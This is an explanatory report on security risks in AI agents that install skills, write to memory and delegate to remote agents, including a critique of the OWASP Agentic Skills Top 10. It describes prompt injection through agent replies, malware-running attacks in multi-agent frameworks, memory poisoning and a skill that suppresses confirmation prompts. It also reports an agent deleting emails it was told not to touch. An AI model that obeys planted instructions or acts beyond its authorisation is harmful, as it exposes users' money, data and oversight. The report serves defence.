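*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) is a standard for exchanging one token for another. The assistant presents its token to an authorization server, which can issue a new one that works only for the mail service, permits only the necessary actions and expires within the hour. If the broker's agent needs a translator, it can exchange its own token for a narrower one in the same way. OpenAI recommend that companies use this pattern, starting with a token that represents the task and exchanging it for short-lived credentials as needed.

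Token exchange works only if the authorization server refuses to widen a token's scope and the mail service supports narrow enough permissions. If the service offers only "read all mail", exchange cannot produce a token limited to mail about one shipment. The new token should also go directly to the agent that needs it. The A2A specification warns that every agent in the chain may be able to read credentials passed in messages.

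According to Okta, having to contact the server to add each restriction is a problem when many organisations are involved. Newer token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. Later holders can add more restrictions but can't remove any, and the service can check all of them. Okta reports that no major identity provider supports either format natively.

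Other proposals make a stolen token less useful. In the IETF draft standard *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an agent signs every request with a secret key tied to its token, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't produce the signature. Signing doesn't stop the broker's agent from misusing a token that the firm meant it to have, so the token still needs narrow permissions.

AGNTCY wants to combine these ideas in a credential tied to one agent and one A2A task. The credential would list the permitted actions, limit further delegation and expire quickly. AGNTCY already offers verifiable identities for agents and rules for individual tools, but it doesn't yet issue this credential, and nothing yet links a person's approval to the paused A2A task.

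Narrowing the token isn't enough if the receiving agent has greater powers. Okta describes a weakness in Now Assist, an AI product from the business-software company ServiceNow, that the security company AppOmni disclosed in October 2025. Agents with few privileges could find more privileged agents in the same system and use them to extract data. The privileged agent was a confused deputy, and an attacker could gain more authority as the request passed along the chain. Now Assist was a deployed product, but Okta describes a possible attack, not an actual theft.

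The customs broker's agent might be able to contact the port on behalf of hundreds of importers. If an attacker hijacked the firm's assistant and had it ask for another importer's goods, the broker's agent would have to refuse because of who was asking, even though it could comply.

OpenAI notes that stopping a task might not invalidate tokens already issued to other services, and that revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way. If the owner drops the dispute, she needs to stop the task and revoke the token, or the broker's agent could keep access to the firm's mailbox until the token expires.

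### The reply can carry instructions back

The broker's agent also sends text to the assistant. Its final message might report that the port has reduced the charge and falsely add that the tile supplier has a new bank account. The assistant would read both statements in the same context as the owner's request. If it saved the reply in memory, the false bank details could also affect later payments.

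Unit 42 demonstrated this kind of attack as a proof of concept in late 2025. According to Okta, a financial assistant requested market news from a malicious research assistant, which hid instructions in its response. The financial assistant then bought ten shares without authorization, and the user saw only a news summary. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Unit 42 calls the technique "agent session smuggling". Unit 42 stresses that it found no flaw in A2A itself. The attack depended on the financial assistant following instructions from another agent.

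Okta uses the case to argue for narrower authority along the chain. But in Okta's step-by-step account, the financial assistant made the trade, so restricting the research assistant's token would not have prevented it. Preventing it would have required limiting what the financial assistant could do after reading an outside reply.

### How readily agents trust each other

The main experiments on trust between agents used agents run by one operator, not remote ones. They show how a hostile request can gain credibility as it passes from agent to agent, but they don't measure how often this happens between agents run by different companies.

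Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In most of these systems, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to others that read files, browse the web or run code. The researchers asked each system to open a web page they had prepared. The page led the system to download a file containing harmful code and a fake error message saying that the system had to run the file before reading it.

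The agent that opened the file reported the error to the orchestrator as it would any other problem. The orchestrator relied on the report and told another agent to run the file. None of the agents was malicious, and each behaved roughly as expected.

The researchers ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. On average across the models, the attack ran the harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the set-up. These averages appear somewhat higher, between 49% and 77%, when calculated from the models' individual rates. With three older prompt-injection texts, the success rate was at most 1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers designed the new attack for these systems but took the older texts from earlier studies.

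GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when the user asked for it directly, and it refused outright 72% of the time. But in the web attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts. One agent's refusal also didn't always protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program, but the file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

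*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of asking 18 models to install malware on a test machine. The request came from a user, from hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. The researchers tried six versions of the request up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once.

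| Who or what made the request | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Llama 4, one of the models, did not run the malware when the instruction came from the user or the document, but ran it when another agent asked. In all the successful attacks through documents or other agents, the user still received a correct answer to the original question, and so could not tell from the answer that anything had gone wrong.

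The 100% figure doesn't mean that agents always obey each other. If a model had a 5% chance of giving in on each of 18 independent attempts, it would still have about a 60% chance of counting as vulnerable:

$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

The second agent's role also made refusal less likely. Its only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions in a terminal, and it received the command without the suspicious text that had surrounded it in the document. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker standards to other agents than to people. The experiment partly supports that, but it can't separate trust in another agent from obedience to an assigned role.

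Both studies were laboratory tests of models that have since been replaced. Triedman and colleagues used models from 2024, and the newest model in the other study came out in July 2025. Current models resist ordinary prompt injection much better, so attacks would probably succeed less often in these tests. The mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model, though. An agent can pass on a hostile request without the context that would have made it look suspicious, and the next agent has less reason to refuse.

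### Responsibility becomes hard to trace

Suppose the port receives a letter from the firm's account admitting that the firm declared too low a value for the tiles. The owner never agreed to this and wants to know how it happened. Her assistant's log shows the request it sent and the result it received. The broker has its own log of what its agent did, and the translation company has another. The mail server's log may show only that someone used a valid token for the firm's account.

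If the agents passed on a copied token, the port and the mail server can't identify which agent wrote the letter. Okta warns that by the third handover, an ordinary OAuth token contains no cryptographic link to the person or agent that started the task. Token exchange can record that link. In an AGNTCY example, the token identifies the user, the agent now acting for her and the agent that acted before it. The mail server could then log that the broker's agent sent the letter after the firm's assistant delegated the task.

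A2A makes tracing a little easier by giving every task an ID and letting agents group related tasks. Ghumare still considers tracing one of the standard's practical gaps, because one request may pass through several agents, gateways and tools, each with separate records. The companies running these systems would have to agree to record matching IDs and to share their logs after an incident.

The broker's agent might have written the letter because of a mistake in the translation or a hidden sentence in a shipping document. Even with a perfect record of identities, the token would identify the agent that acted but not the text that influenced it. To find that text, an investigator would need the agent's context, which contains the broker's private instructions and perhaps other clients' data.

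OpenAI holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. That gives the port someone to contact, but it doesn't settle how the firm and the broker should divide the loss. The firm would do better to agree on that division in a contract before its assistant delegates anything.

### What five agents do to the risk

Each agent in a chain gives an attacker another way in. Suppose a task involves five agents, including the firm's assistant, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each one. The chance that all five remain safe is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or about 90.4%. The chance that the attacker compromises at least one is therefore

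$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or about 10%. With ten agents, it would be about 18%. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a general rate.

Real agents aren't fully independent, since several may use the same model or read the same hostile document. In the extreme case, an attack compromises either all five agents or none. The chance that at least one is compromised is then only 2%, but a successful attacker controls the entire chain. Using different models would make that outcome less likely but would raise the chance that at least one agent is compromised.

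How much an attacker gains depends on what each agent holds. If all five have a copy of the assistant's token, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting the assistant's full authority. If authority narrows along the chain, the attacker can get full authority directly only by compromising the assistant itself, which has a 2% chance of happening. There is a further 7.6% chance that the attacker compromises only other agents and gets their smaller set of permissions. The attacker could still try to reach the assistant through a hostile reply, so the risk to its full authority would be somewhat above 2%.

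### When delegation is safer

Handling the customs dispute alone would also be risky, so the five-agent calculation doesn't show that the assistant should do everything itself. The assistant would need to read the port's documents, and perhaps install another skill written by a stranger, while it had access to the firm's email and accounts. A hidden instruction in one of those documents could lead to a fraudulent payment.

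The broker's agent could read the same documents with access to only one shipment. If an attacker hijacked it, the firm might lose the dispute and some confidential papers, but the attacker would have no direct route to the firm's accounts. OpenAI uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible with a company's security controls in place. By that measure, a specialised agent with little data and narrow authority can be safer than a single agent with all the data and authority, even though delegation adds another agent to the system.

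Delegation helps only if it removes some risk from the assistant. If the assistant reads all the port's documents before forwarding them, or keeps its own access to the port's systems, the firm still has the original risk and has added the broker's. The benefit is greatest when the documents go straight to the broker and the assistant never sees them.

The firm also has to limit what comes back. A2A messages can contain structured data as well as prose, so the firm could accept only a case number, a decision from a fixed list and an amount. The harness could check those fields and discard everything else. A dishonest broker could still report the wrong amount, but it couldn't add a paragraph about the tile supplier's new bank account. The firm would lose useful explanations, though a person could read those separately.

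Specialisation creates a further risk when many firms use the same broker. A criminal may put more effort into attacking an agent that serves 500 importers than one that serves a single shop-fitter, and one successful attack could expose all 500. The broker may have much better security than a small firm could afford, but the firm can't confirm that from the agent card.

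## What the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 covers and leaves out

A small firm that cannot inspect a broker's agent or a stranger's skill may look for a published checklist. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten main security risks in web applications, has started one for skills. *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) describes ten risks, with attack scenarios and countermeasures for each. OWASP shortens the title to AST10, which is also the label of the last risk.

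### The ten entries

The skills list is an incubator project, OWASP's label for work at an early stage. Ken Huang, a security researcher, leads it with six co-leaders. In March, OWASP (2026) labelled the project's web page version 1.0, although the page described the launch as still in preparation. The full June document has a lower version number, 0.5, and its entries still carry a March date. OWASP does not appear to have published a later version.

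| Entry | Severity | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AST01 Malicious Skills | Critical | A skill that looks useful contains an attack in its code or its instructions |
| AST02 Supply Chain Compromise | Critical | An attacker abuses a registry, a publisher's account or a package the skill depends on |
| AST03 Over-Privileged Skills | High | A skill has more access than its job requires |
| AST04 Insecure Metadata | High | A publisher gives a false name, description, permission list or risk level |
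| AST05 Unsafe Deserialization | High | Loading a skill's settings runs code hidden in them |
| AST06 Weak Isolation | High | A skill runs with the agent's full access to files, programs and the network |
| AST07 Update Drift | Medium | Users miss security fixes, or their agents automatically accept harmful updates |
| AST08 Poor Scanning | Medium | Scanners miss attacks, especially those written in ordinary prose |
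| AST09 No Governance | Medium | An organisation does not know which skills it runs and cannot withdraw them |
| AST10 Cross-Platform Reuse | Medium | A skill loses its warnings or limits when someone moves it to another agent product |

### Where the three capabilities appear

The OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 focuses on installation. AST01 and AST02 cover who wrote or altered a skill, and AST04 covers what its publisher claims about it. AST05 covers what happens while the skill loads, AST07 covers its later versions, and AST08 covers the checks that should catch a bad skill. The other four entries mostly concern how much harm an installed skill can do and who keeps track of installed skills.

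AST05 describes an attack through deserialization, the step in which a program turns a file's text into data it can use. The audits of malicious skills did not single out this attack. Some programs that read YAML, the format at the top of many SKILL.md files, accept special tags that run code during this step, so a hostile skill could act before the model had read any of it. OWASP recommends software that rejects such tags. The entry cites skills that fetched their payload during installation and known weaknesses in YAML readers, but no attack that used the tags against a real agent.

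The list covers memory as something a bad skill damages by writing to it. In one AST01 scenario, a skill writes hostile text to MEMORY.md, the file where OpenClaw keeps its notes. In another, a skill writes to SOUL.md, which holds the agent's standing description of itself. AST03 covers a skill that asks for write access to both files and uses it to plant lasting instructions.

Most of the memory attacks researchers have tested do not require an installed skill. If a supplier's email or a web page leads the invoice assistant to store a false address, no entry on the list applies directly.

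A vulnerability in Claude Code illustrates a problem that the list comes close to covering but doesn't. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, which researchers at Cisco found. A developer copies a project, and Claude Code offers to install its missing software packages. When the developer agrees, one of the packages changes the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. Claude Code loaded the user's memories into the system prompt, so the planted text acted as a standing instruction and affected other projects, even after a restart.

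The developer had approved an ordinary installation and was never asked about the memory. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, which closed the route the researchers had found. OWASP partly covers the case in AST02, where it advises teams to treat hooks and other project settings as executable code, but the countermeasures in AST02 include no protection for memory.

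The Top 10 hardly mentions delegation. In one AST09 scenario, the first agent in a chain passes malicious instructions to later agents without any human check, but the cause is still a compromised skill. The document has no advice on checking an agent card, narrowing a token's permissions before handing it over or limiting what a remote agent may send back. Two of its general recommendations would help, though. AST03 calls for separate, limited credentials for each skill, and AST09 calls for each agent to have its own identity and credentials that the organisation changes regularly.

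### Where the list asks for human review

The skills list does not contain a single rule about approval. Instead, requests for human review are spread over several entries:

- **New skills (AST09).** Organisations should have an approval process for every installation and treat skills as software that needs a security review.
- **Updates (AST07).** A person should approve any skill update in a business.
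- **Access to memory and identity files (AST03).** A skill that asks to write to SOUL.md, MEMORY.md or AGENTS.md, another file of standing instructions, should get "elevated review".
- **Replacements (AST06).** A user should explicitly confirm when a skill in a project folder would override one the agent already has.

AST01 adds that an agent should never automatically carry out a skill's "Prerequisites" section, the part that the ClawHavoc attackers used to spread malware.

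If the shop-fitting firm followed all of this for its Portuguese tax skill, the owner would approve the installation and each new version, and she would look more closely at the skill if it needed permission to write to memory. The assistant could still read a fraudulent invoice and save its false bank details to memory without anyone reviewing the note. OWASP recommends reviewing a skill's permission to write, but not the content the agent writes, which is what causes the harm. AST09 recommends logging memory writes, which would help the firm investigate afterwards but would not stop the write. The Top 10 also has no recommendation to get approval before the assistant hands work to another company's agent.

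The OWASP list supports separate approval for installing skills, supports it partly for memory and offers almost nothing on delegation. It also gives reviewers little guidance, since it neither defines "elevated review" nor sets a time limit for approving updates. The missing time limit matters because AST07 warns about both installing malicious updates and going without security fixes. If the owner takes a month to approve a new version, the firm avoids rushing into a malicious update but also goes that month without a security fix.

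### The proposed manifest

Some of this review could be automated if each skill came with a reliable statement of what it needs. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes a standard manifest, a file that lists a skill's permissions in a form software can check. OWASP designed it mainly for AST10, because a skill can lose its limits when someone moves it to a platform that records them differently. For example, a skill marked as destructive on one platform may lose that warning on another that has no field for it.

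A manifest for the tax skill might contain these settings:

| Field | Setting for the tax skill | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Files it may read | The folder of incoming invoices | Keeps the skill away from other documents |
| Files it may write | One results file | Limits what it can change |
| Files it may not write | SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, AGENTS.md | Protects the agent's memory and standing instructions |
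| Network | The tax authority's website only | Blocks connections to any other address |
| Commands | Not allowed | Stops it from running programs through the command line |
| Risk tier | L1, on a scale from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive) | Lets the firm set rules by level of risk |
| Content hash and signature | Values for this version | Reveal any later change to the package |

The network setting is an improvement on a yes-or-no permission because it would let this skill reach only the tax authority. With general network access, the skill could send the firm's invoices anywhere.

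A manifest is only text, so the harness has to enforce it. OWASP therefore asks for limits that apply while the skill runs. It also recommends testing the skill in a sandbox to see whether its behaviour matches its declared permissions. Even then, a skill can misuse access it legitimately has. The tax skill could write a wrong total to its results file without breaking any rule in the manifest.

According to OWASP, the format protects memory by denying writes to the three files by default, and a skill needs an explicit exception to change them. However, the specification's rules for a valid manifest do not require the line that denies these writes. They require a permissions section and expect network access to be closed unless a policy allows an exception. If a publisher omits the line about memory, the manifest can still be valid, and the specification leaves open whether the harness should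 allow the write.

The rule also protects only files with particular names, so a ban on writing to MEMORY.md would have no effect on the many memory systems that keep their entries in a database. And a skill can get text into memory without touching the file, by instructing the agent to remember something. The agent would then write it with its own memory tool. To block that, the harness would have to record which skill prompted the call, and the format does not explain how.

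The publisher also fills in the risk tier and the scan result, including the scanner's name and the date, which a firm might use to decide how much review a skill needs. A criminal could enter "L0" and "pass" and sign the manifest with his own key. AST04 warns about false risk tiers and recommends comparing them with the permissions the skill requests, so a firm should treat both fields as claims and run its own scan.

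One of the format's stated goals, letting organisations govern skills "without per-skill manual review", conflicts with AST09's recommendation that every installation be approved. The two could be compatible if software rejected clearly unacceptable skills and a person reviewed the rest, but OWASP does not set out such a division. In March, OWASP still listed adoption by at least two major registries as a goal, so firms cannot yet assume that skills will come with this manifest.

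### What the agentic applications list adds

A separate OWASP list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, covers much of what the Agentic Skills Top 10 leaves out. It was published on 9 December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The list deals with agents in general, and four of its ten entries (ASI01 to ASI10) apply directly to the three capabilities: Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03), Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

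| Capability | Entries on the skills list | Entries on the agentic applications list |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a skill | AST01, AST02, AST04, AST05, AST07 and AST08 directly; the other four limit the harm | ASI04 |
| Writing to memory | AST01 and AST03, if a skill does the writing | ASI06, whatever the source of the text |
| Delegating to a remote agent | AST09, in one scenario | ASI03 for authority, ASI04 for poisoned agent cards, ASI07 for messages |

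The memory entry, ASI06, fills the largest gap. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, illustrates it with the attack on Google's Gemini. An attacker supplies text that Gemini saves to its long-term memory, and the assistant gives wrong answers weeks later. The attack doesn't require an installed skill. Sotiropoulos recommends validating content before the agent stores it and keeping unchecked outside data out of memory. These measures would cover the supplier's email, but experiments with memory filters have shown that a plausible false address is hard to recognise.

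For ASI03, Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub. During a handover, the token leaks to another agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private project public or delete it. The second agent is a confused deputy, much as the customs broker's agent would be if it received a copy of the firm's email token. The slides recommend tying each token to a single workflow, which would limit what an attacker could do with a leaked one.

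ASI07 covers messages between agents. In its example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description. Other agents accept it as genuine and send it instructions, which it can read or alter. Signed messages and identity checks on both sides would prevent this but, like a signed agent card, would not show whether the broker was honest. The entry's definition includes checking the meaning of messages, but the slides give no method for it.

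ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, is relevant to any approval step. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the firm's policy requirements. A poisoned memory influenced that verification, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. The skills list calls for approvals in several places but has no entry on people approving the wrong thing because the agent misinformed them.

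The evidence behind the four main entries is uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks on their list "are not theoretical" and name an incident or demonstrated exploit for six of the ten. Those six include ASI04 and ASI06 but not ASI03 or ASI07, the two entries that matter most for delegation. This fits the research on remote agents, which consists mainly of demonstrations and laboratory tests.

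The June document links each entry to older OWASP lists and standards, general catalogues of software weaknesses and MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's model of agent threats. It doesn't link any entry to ASI03, ASI06 or ASI07, so a reader who starts with the skills list may never find the agentic applications list that contains them.

### Evidence from security companies

Much of the evidence in the skills list comes from companies that sell security products. Four of the nine figures in OWASP's main statistical table in March come from Snyk, and most of the others come from firms such as Antiy, SecurityScorecard and Endor Labs. These companies did much of the early research, and some of it is careful, but they gain customers when the problem looks large. The June document is better sourced because it adds the peer-reviewed study by Liu and colleagues.

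More seriously, OWASP sometimes misstates the figures. Snyk found critical issues in 13.4% of all the skills it scanned, which OWASP reported correctly in March. The June document's entry on scanning instead gives 13.4% as the share of skills with critical issues that simple pattern matching missed, although the figure does not measure how well pattern matching works.

Two figures in AST01 have similar faults. OWASP attributes 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHavoc and says they all shared one control server. But Antiy's count of 1,184 included packages from every campaign on ClawHub, and in March OWASP linked only 335 skills to that server. The entry also says Snyk found that every malicious skill combined code with hostile instructions, but Snyk's technical report found hostile instructions in 91% of them.

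A third kind of mistake is drawing a conclusion that the data don't support. AST08 reports that SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, found likely malicious intent in 5.2% of skills, and OWASP treats this as evidence that a scanner built for skills finds problems that others miss. Showing that would require checking how many of the warnings were correct. If only 0.16% of skills were malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, at most about 3% of the warnings would be correct (0.16 ÷ 5.2).

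Some of the evidence does not involve skills. AST03 and AST09 cite the case of Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, who asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted many emails before she could stop it. Her case is a good reason to limit an agent's access, but no skill caused the deletions. AST06 and AST07 cite ClawJacked, a flaw that let a malicious website take control of an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's computer. Vetting skills would not have prevented either problem.

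The basic advice holds despite these errors, because a firm should check a skill's source whether 2% or 12% of a marketplace is malicious. But anyone who needs a figure for a budget or a risk assessment should take it from the original study.

### Severity ratings and cross-references

OWASP rates two entries Critical, four High and four Medium, without giving a formula or criteria. The order would differ depending on whether the ratings reflect how often something happens, how much harm it does or how hard it is to fix. ClawJacked scores 9.9 out of 10 on the usual severity scale for software flaws, yet OWASP uses it as evidence for a Medium entry. A category can reasonably rank below its worst case, but readers can't tell whether that is why OWASP chose Medium.

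The order of the list could mislead a firm with little time. AST09 is rated only Medium, but it includes the approval process and the inventory of installed skills. Malicious skills are rated Critical, and without an inventory the firm would not know whether a newly discovered one was on its machines.

OWASP's related tools do not fill this gap. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a sister project that Huang also leads, works on severity scores for flaws in agents, but the June document does not use it to rank the ten entries. OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* takes users through ten questions about their skills, but OWASP describes the results as educational and advises adding a professional review.

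Some of the cross-references also don't match OWASP's 2025 list of risks in language models. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model too much power to act, appears as LLM08 in AST06 and as LLM09 in AST03 and AST09. In the 2025 list, as Sotiropoulos shows, it is LLM06. LLM08 covers weaknesses in the stores that models search for information, and LLM09 covers misinformation. A company that used the cross-references to match controls to risks would file weak isolation under the wrong heading.

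Some of the examples have technical faults too. The sample code for checking signatures reads only one file, so it would not detect a changed script elsewhere in the skill's folder. The sample secure skill for Claude Code is a JSON file with a setting that requires signatures, but Claude Code's skills are folders built around SKILL.md. Someone who copied the sample might wrongly believe that signatures were required.

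### Using it as a checklist

The skills list is most useful as a reminder of things a firm might otherwise forget, such as the inventory in AST09. For each skill, OWASP recommends recording the name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan result. A shop-fitting firm with four skills could keep this in a spreadsheet. In the same entry, OWASP warns about skills that stay active with the credentials of an employee who has left, and recommends removing them as part of the leaving process.

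Other items are equally practical for a small firm. It can pin each skill to a hash, rescan skills periodically as scanners improve, and refuse any skill that requests more access than it needs. It can also run its agent in a sandbox if the product offers one.

However, the owner cannot carry out many of the countermeasures herself. Only a registry can keep a public log of every upload and change, and only the maker of an agent can choose a safe way of reading settings files. AST01 has separate lists for publishers, platform operators and users, but the rest of the document mixes their duties together. The owner would have to work out which ones are hers, and for the rest she could only ask her supplier.

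The March page offers a shorter test, which OWASP credits to the programmer Simon Willison and Palo Alto Networks. A skill is especially dangerous if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The invoice assistant meets all three conditions because it can see the accounts, reads suppliers' emails and sends replies. Removing any one of them makes data harder to steal. But the test is mainly about theft, so an assistant that doesn't meet all three conditions could still store a false bank account from an invoice and use it the next month. To cover that risk and the broker's agent, the firm would need to add checks based on ASI03, ASI06 and ASI07.

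## Why these three actions call for separate approval

The shop-fitting firm's owner could add those checks one at a time. But installing a skill, writing to memory and delegating to a remote agent are risky for some of the same reasons, which support a general rule that an agent should ask before doing any of them, even if the user has already approved the task.

### The argument and its premises

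The argument has four premises:

1. The effect outlasts the task or escapes it.
2. The action shapes later decisions, including which later requests reach the user.
3. It extends trust to an outside party.
4. It is costly to undo.

If these hold, permission for the task should not count as permission for the action. When the owner asks the assistant to process an invoice, she has one invoice in mind and can check the result. She has not considered how the assistant will treat next month's invoices or whether another company should read her mail. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For a £500 payment, that is the loss of £500, but for installing the Portuguese tax skill, it includes anything the assistant does under the skill's instructions until someone next checks.

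All four premises hold for a stranger's skill that the agent has already used, but each can fail in other cases.

| Premise | Installing a skill | Writing to memory | Delegating to a remote agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlasts or escapes the task | Holds while the skill stays installed | Holds until the entry expires or someone deletes it | Fails if the agent sends no private data or credentials and keeps nothing from the reply |
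| Shapes later decisions | Holds once the skill's description is in the system prompt | Fails if no later session recalls the entry | Fails if the agent uses the reply once and discards it |
| Extends trust to an outsider | Fails if the firm wrote the skill | Fails if the content came from the owner | Holds, though only slightly if the other agent belongs to the same company |
| Costly to undo | Fails if the agent never used the skill | Fails if someone finds the entry before the agent acts on it | Fails if the remote agent received nothing sensitive and changed nothing |

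If the assistant asks the customs broker's agent for the standard duty on tiles, the exchange may have no lasting effect. The owner's rule about payments above £5,000 involves no outsider, and she can change it quickly. Asking her to approve either would give her very little protection.

The second premise needs the most care because installing a skill can stop later requests from reaching the user. A skill may list tools that the agent can use without asking. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of what skills can reach, at least one major agent stops showing confirmation prompts for the listed tools, and the list comes with the skill in every project where it is installed. The user might approve what looks like a set of tax instructions and never see a later request to run a command. Li and colleagues describe a broader version in which a skill changes the agent's settings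 to authorise dangerous operations in advance. The change then applies to all the agent's tasks, including those that do not involve the skill.

A memory entry can have a similar effect only if the model decides when to request approval. A note that the owner no longer wants to see large payments might lead the model to stop asking, but it could not override a payment limit enforced by the harness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. The second premise is weaker for memory at a firm that follows this advice, although a false note can still affect what the assistant puts in an approval request.

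Delegation also affects later requests. As AGNTCY explains, if the broker's agent needs more authority, it first asks the firm's assistant, which has to obtain the permission. An assistant that already has broad permissions might grant the request without involving the owner.

The premises therefore work better as tests of individual actions than as claims about every action in the three categories. They also apply to some actions outside those categories. A scheduled job, a change to the agent's own settings and a rule that forwards the firm's email can all outlast the task and affect later events, so a firm that accepts the argument should require separate approval for those too.

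### How the three combine

The capabilities are more dangerous together, because an attacker can use one to reach the next. Suppose the Portuguese tax skill is malicious:

1. The assistant installs the skill, which reads the tax invoices correctly. It also adds a line to the assistant's standing notes that names a certain company's agent as the firm's customs broker.
2. Two weeks later, a scanner flags the skill and the owner deletes it. The line stays in the notes.
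3. The following month, the port charges too much for a shipment. The assistant reads its notes and delegates the dispute to the named agent, which belongs to the attacker. It sends the invoices and a token for the firm's mailbox.

By the third stage, the assistant is using a legitimate tool for a task the owner requested. The skill is gone, so another scan of the skills folder would find nothing.

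The full chain is hypothetical, but real skills have carried out parts of it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes devinism, an OpenClaw skill presented as "the first AI religion" and as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. Its installer copies the skill into the local skills folder and adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads every time it runs. Deleting the skill's folder may leave those reminders in place. An attacker could use the same method to weaken an agent's safety rules or make it prefer certain websites.

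VirusTotal also examined a skill called wake-up, which installs a file named HEARTBEAT.md and has the agent process it every four hours. The agent then contacts an outside server for new instructions and uploads data. VirusTotal thought this might be an art project or a social experiment. *ClawdPwned* lists a skill from the same account, with almost the same name, as likely malicious because it poisons the agent's memory. The two sources disagree about the purpose, but both describe a skill that gives an outsider continuing influence over the agent.

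OWASP reports that skills in the ClawHavoc campaign wrote malicious instructions into MEMORY.md and SOUL.md. It does not name a skill that did so, and Koi's and Antiy's accounts of the campaign focus on password theft, so devinism is better evidence that a published skill has edited these files.

The last stage has a partial parallel too. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by their goals, one of which is to register the agent with an outside control server. Another skill in the study sent every matching request, including details of the user's investments, through a server the attacker controlled. Neither case used A2A, but in both the user's agent ended up working with a system the user had not chosen. A skill can also include delegation in its ordinary instructions. *SkillGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling skills'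 permissions, notes that some skills contain logic for passing work to other skills, agents or servers.

A malicious instruction can return to an agent's context from stored text, even without a malicious skill. In a demonstration from *Scan Before You Install* (2026), an instruction hidden in a GitHub issue returned through the agent's saved conversation history. The agent had permission to read that history and to send Slack messages. Each permission was reasonable alone, but with both, the agent could follow the hidden instruction and send data out.

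Separate approvals would give the owner three chances to stop the tax skill's attack. If she had a 30% chance of noticing the problem at each stage, and the chances were independent, she would catch it with probability

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

compared with 0.30 if she reviewed only the installation. The real improvement might be smaller, because a note that calls the attacker's company "our customs broker" could reassure her at the third stage. On the other hand, the later requests may be easier to judge. She might not understand a script, but she would probably know that she had never hired that broker.

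An approval step attached only to the agent's memory tool could miss the second stage. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tests OpenClaw and similar agents, and includes an attack in which a skill's script writes directly to the memory file without involving the model. To catch that, the firm has to protect the file itself. VirusTotal recommend treating standing instruction files like server login keys, which means keeping them read-only by default, monitoring them for changes and reviewing each edit as if it were code.

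### What cleaning up requires

The clean-up grows at each stage, and after the third stage the firm cannot fully restore the earlier situation.

| What has happened | What the firm has to do | What it may be unable to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The skill is installed but unused | Delete every copy, including those in project folders | Probably nothing |
| The skill has run | Change exposed passwords; look for scheduled jobs, altered settings and new login keys; reinstall the system if in doubt | Theft of any data the skill could read |
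| The skill has written to memory | Find the entry and later entries based on it, or restore an earlier copy | Decisions the assistant made using the entry |
| The assistant has delegated work | Stop the task, revoke its tokens, block the agent and correct anything it did in the firm's name | Disclosure of the documents it received |

Login keys are on the list because VirusTotal found another skill that fetched a weather report and then added the attacker's key to the computer's list of authorised users. If the computer accepted remote logins and the attacker could reach it, the attacker could return without using the agent.

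The memory stage is hard to deal with because the hostile line may look like any other. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reports that OpenClaw stores web pages, the user's commands and output from skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The owner could not list everything the tax skill had written, so she would have to read the notes herself or roll the memory back.

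The order of the cleanup also matters. If the firm cleans the memory while the skill is still active, the skill can write the line again. If the firm changes its passwords while a malicious program is still running, the program can steal the new ones. The safest sequence is to stop the agent, revoke its access from a clean computer, remove the skill and anything it installed, repair the memory, and only then restart the agent with new credentials.

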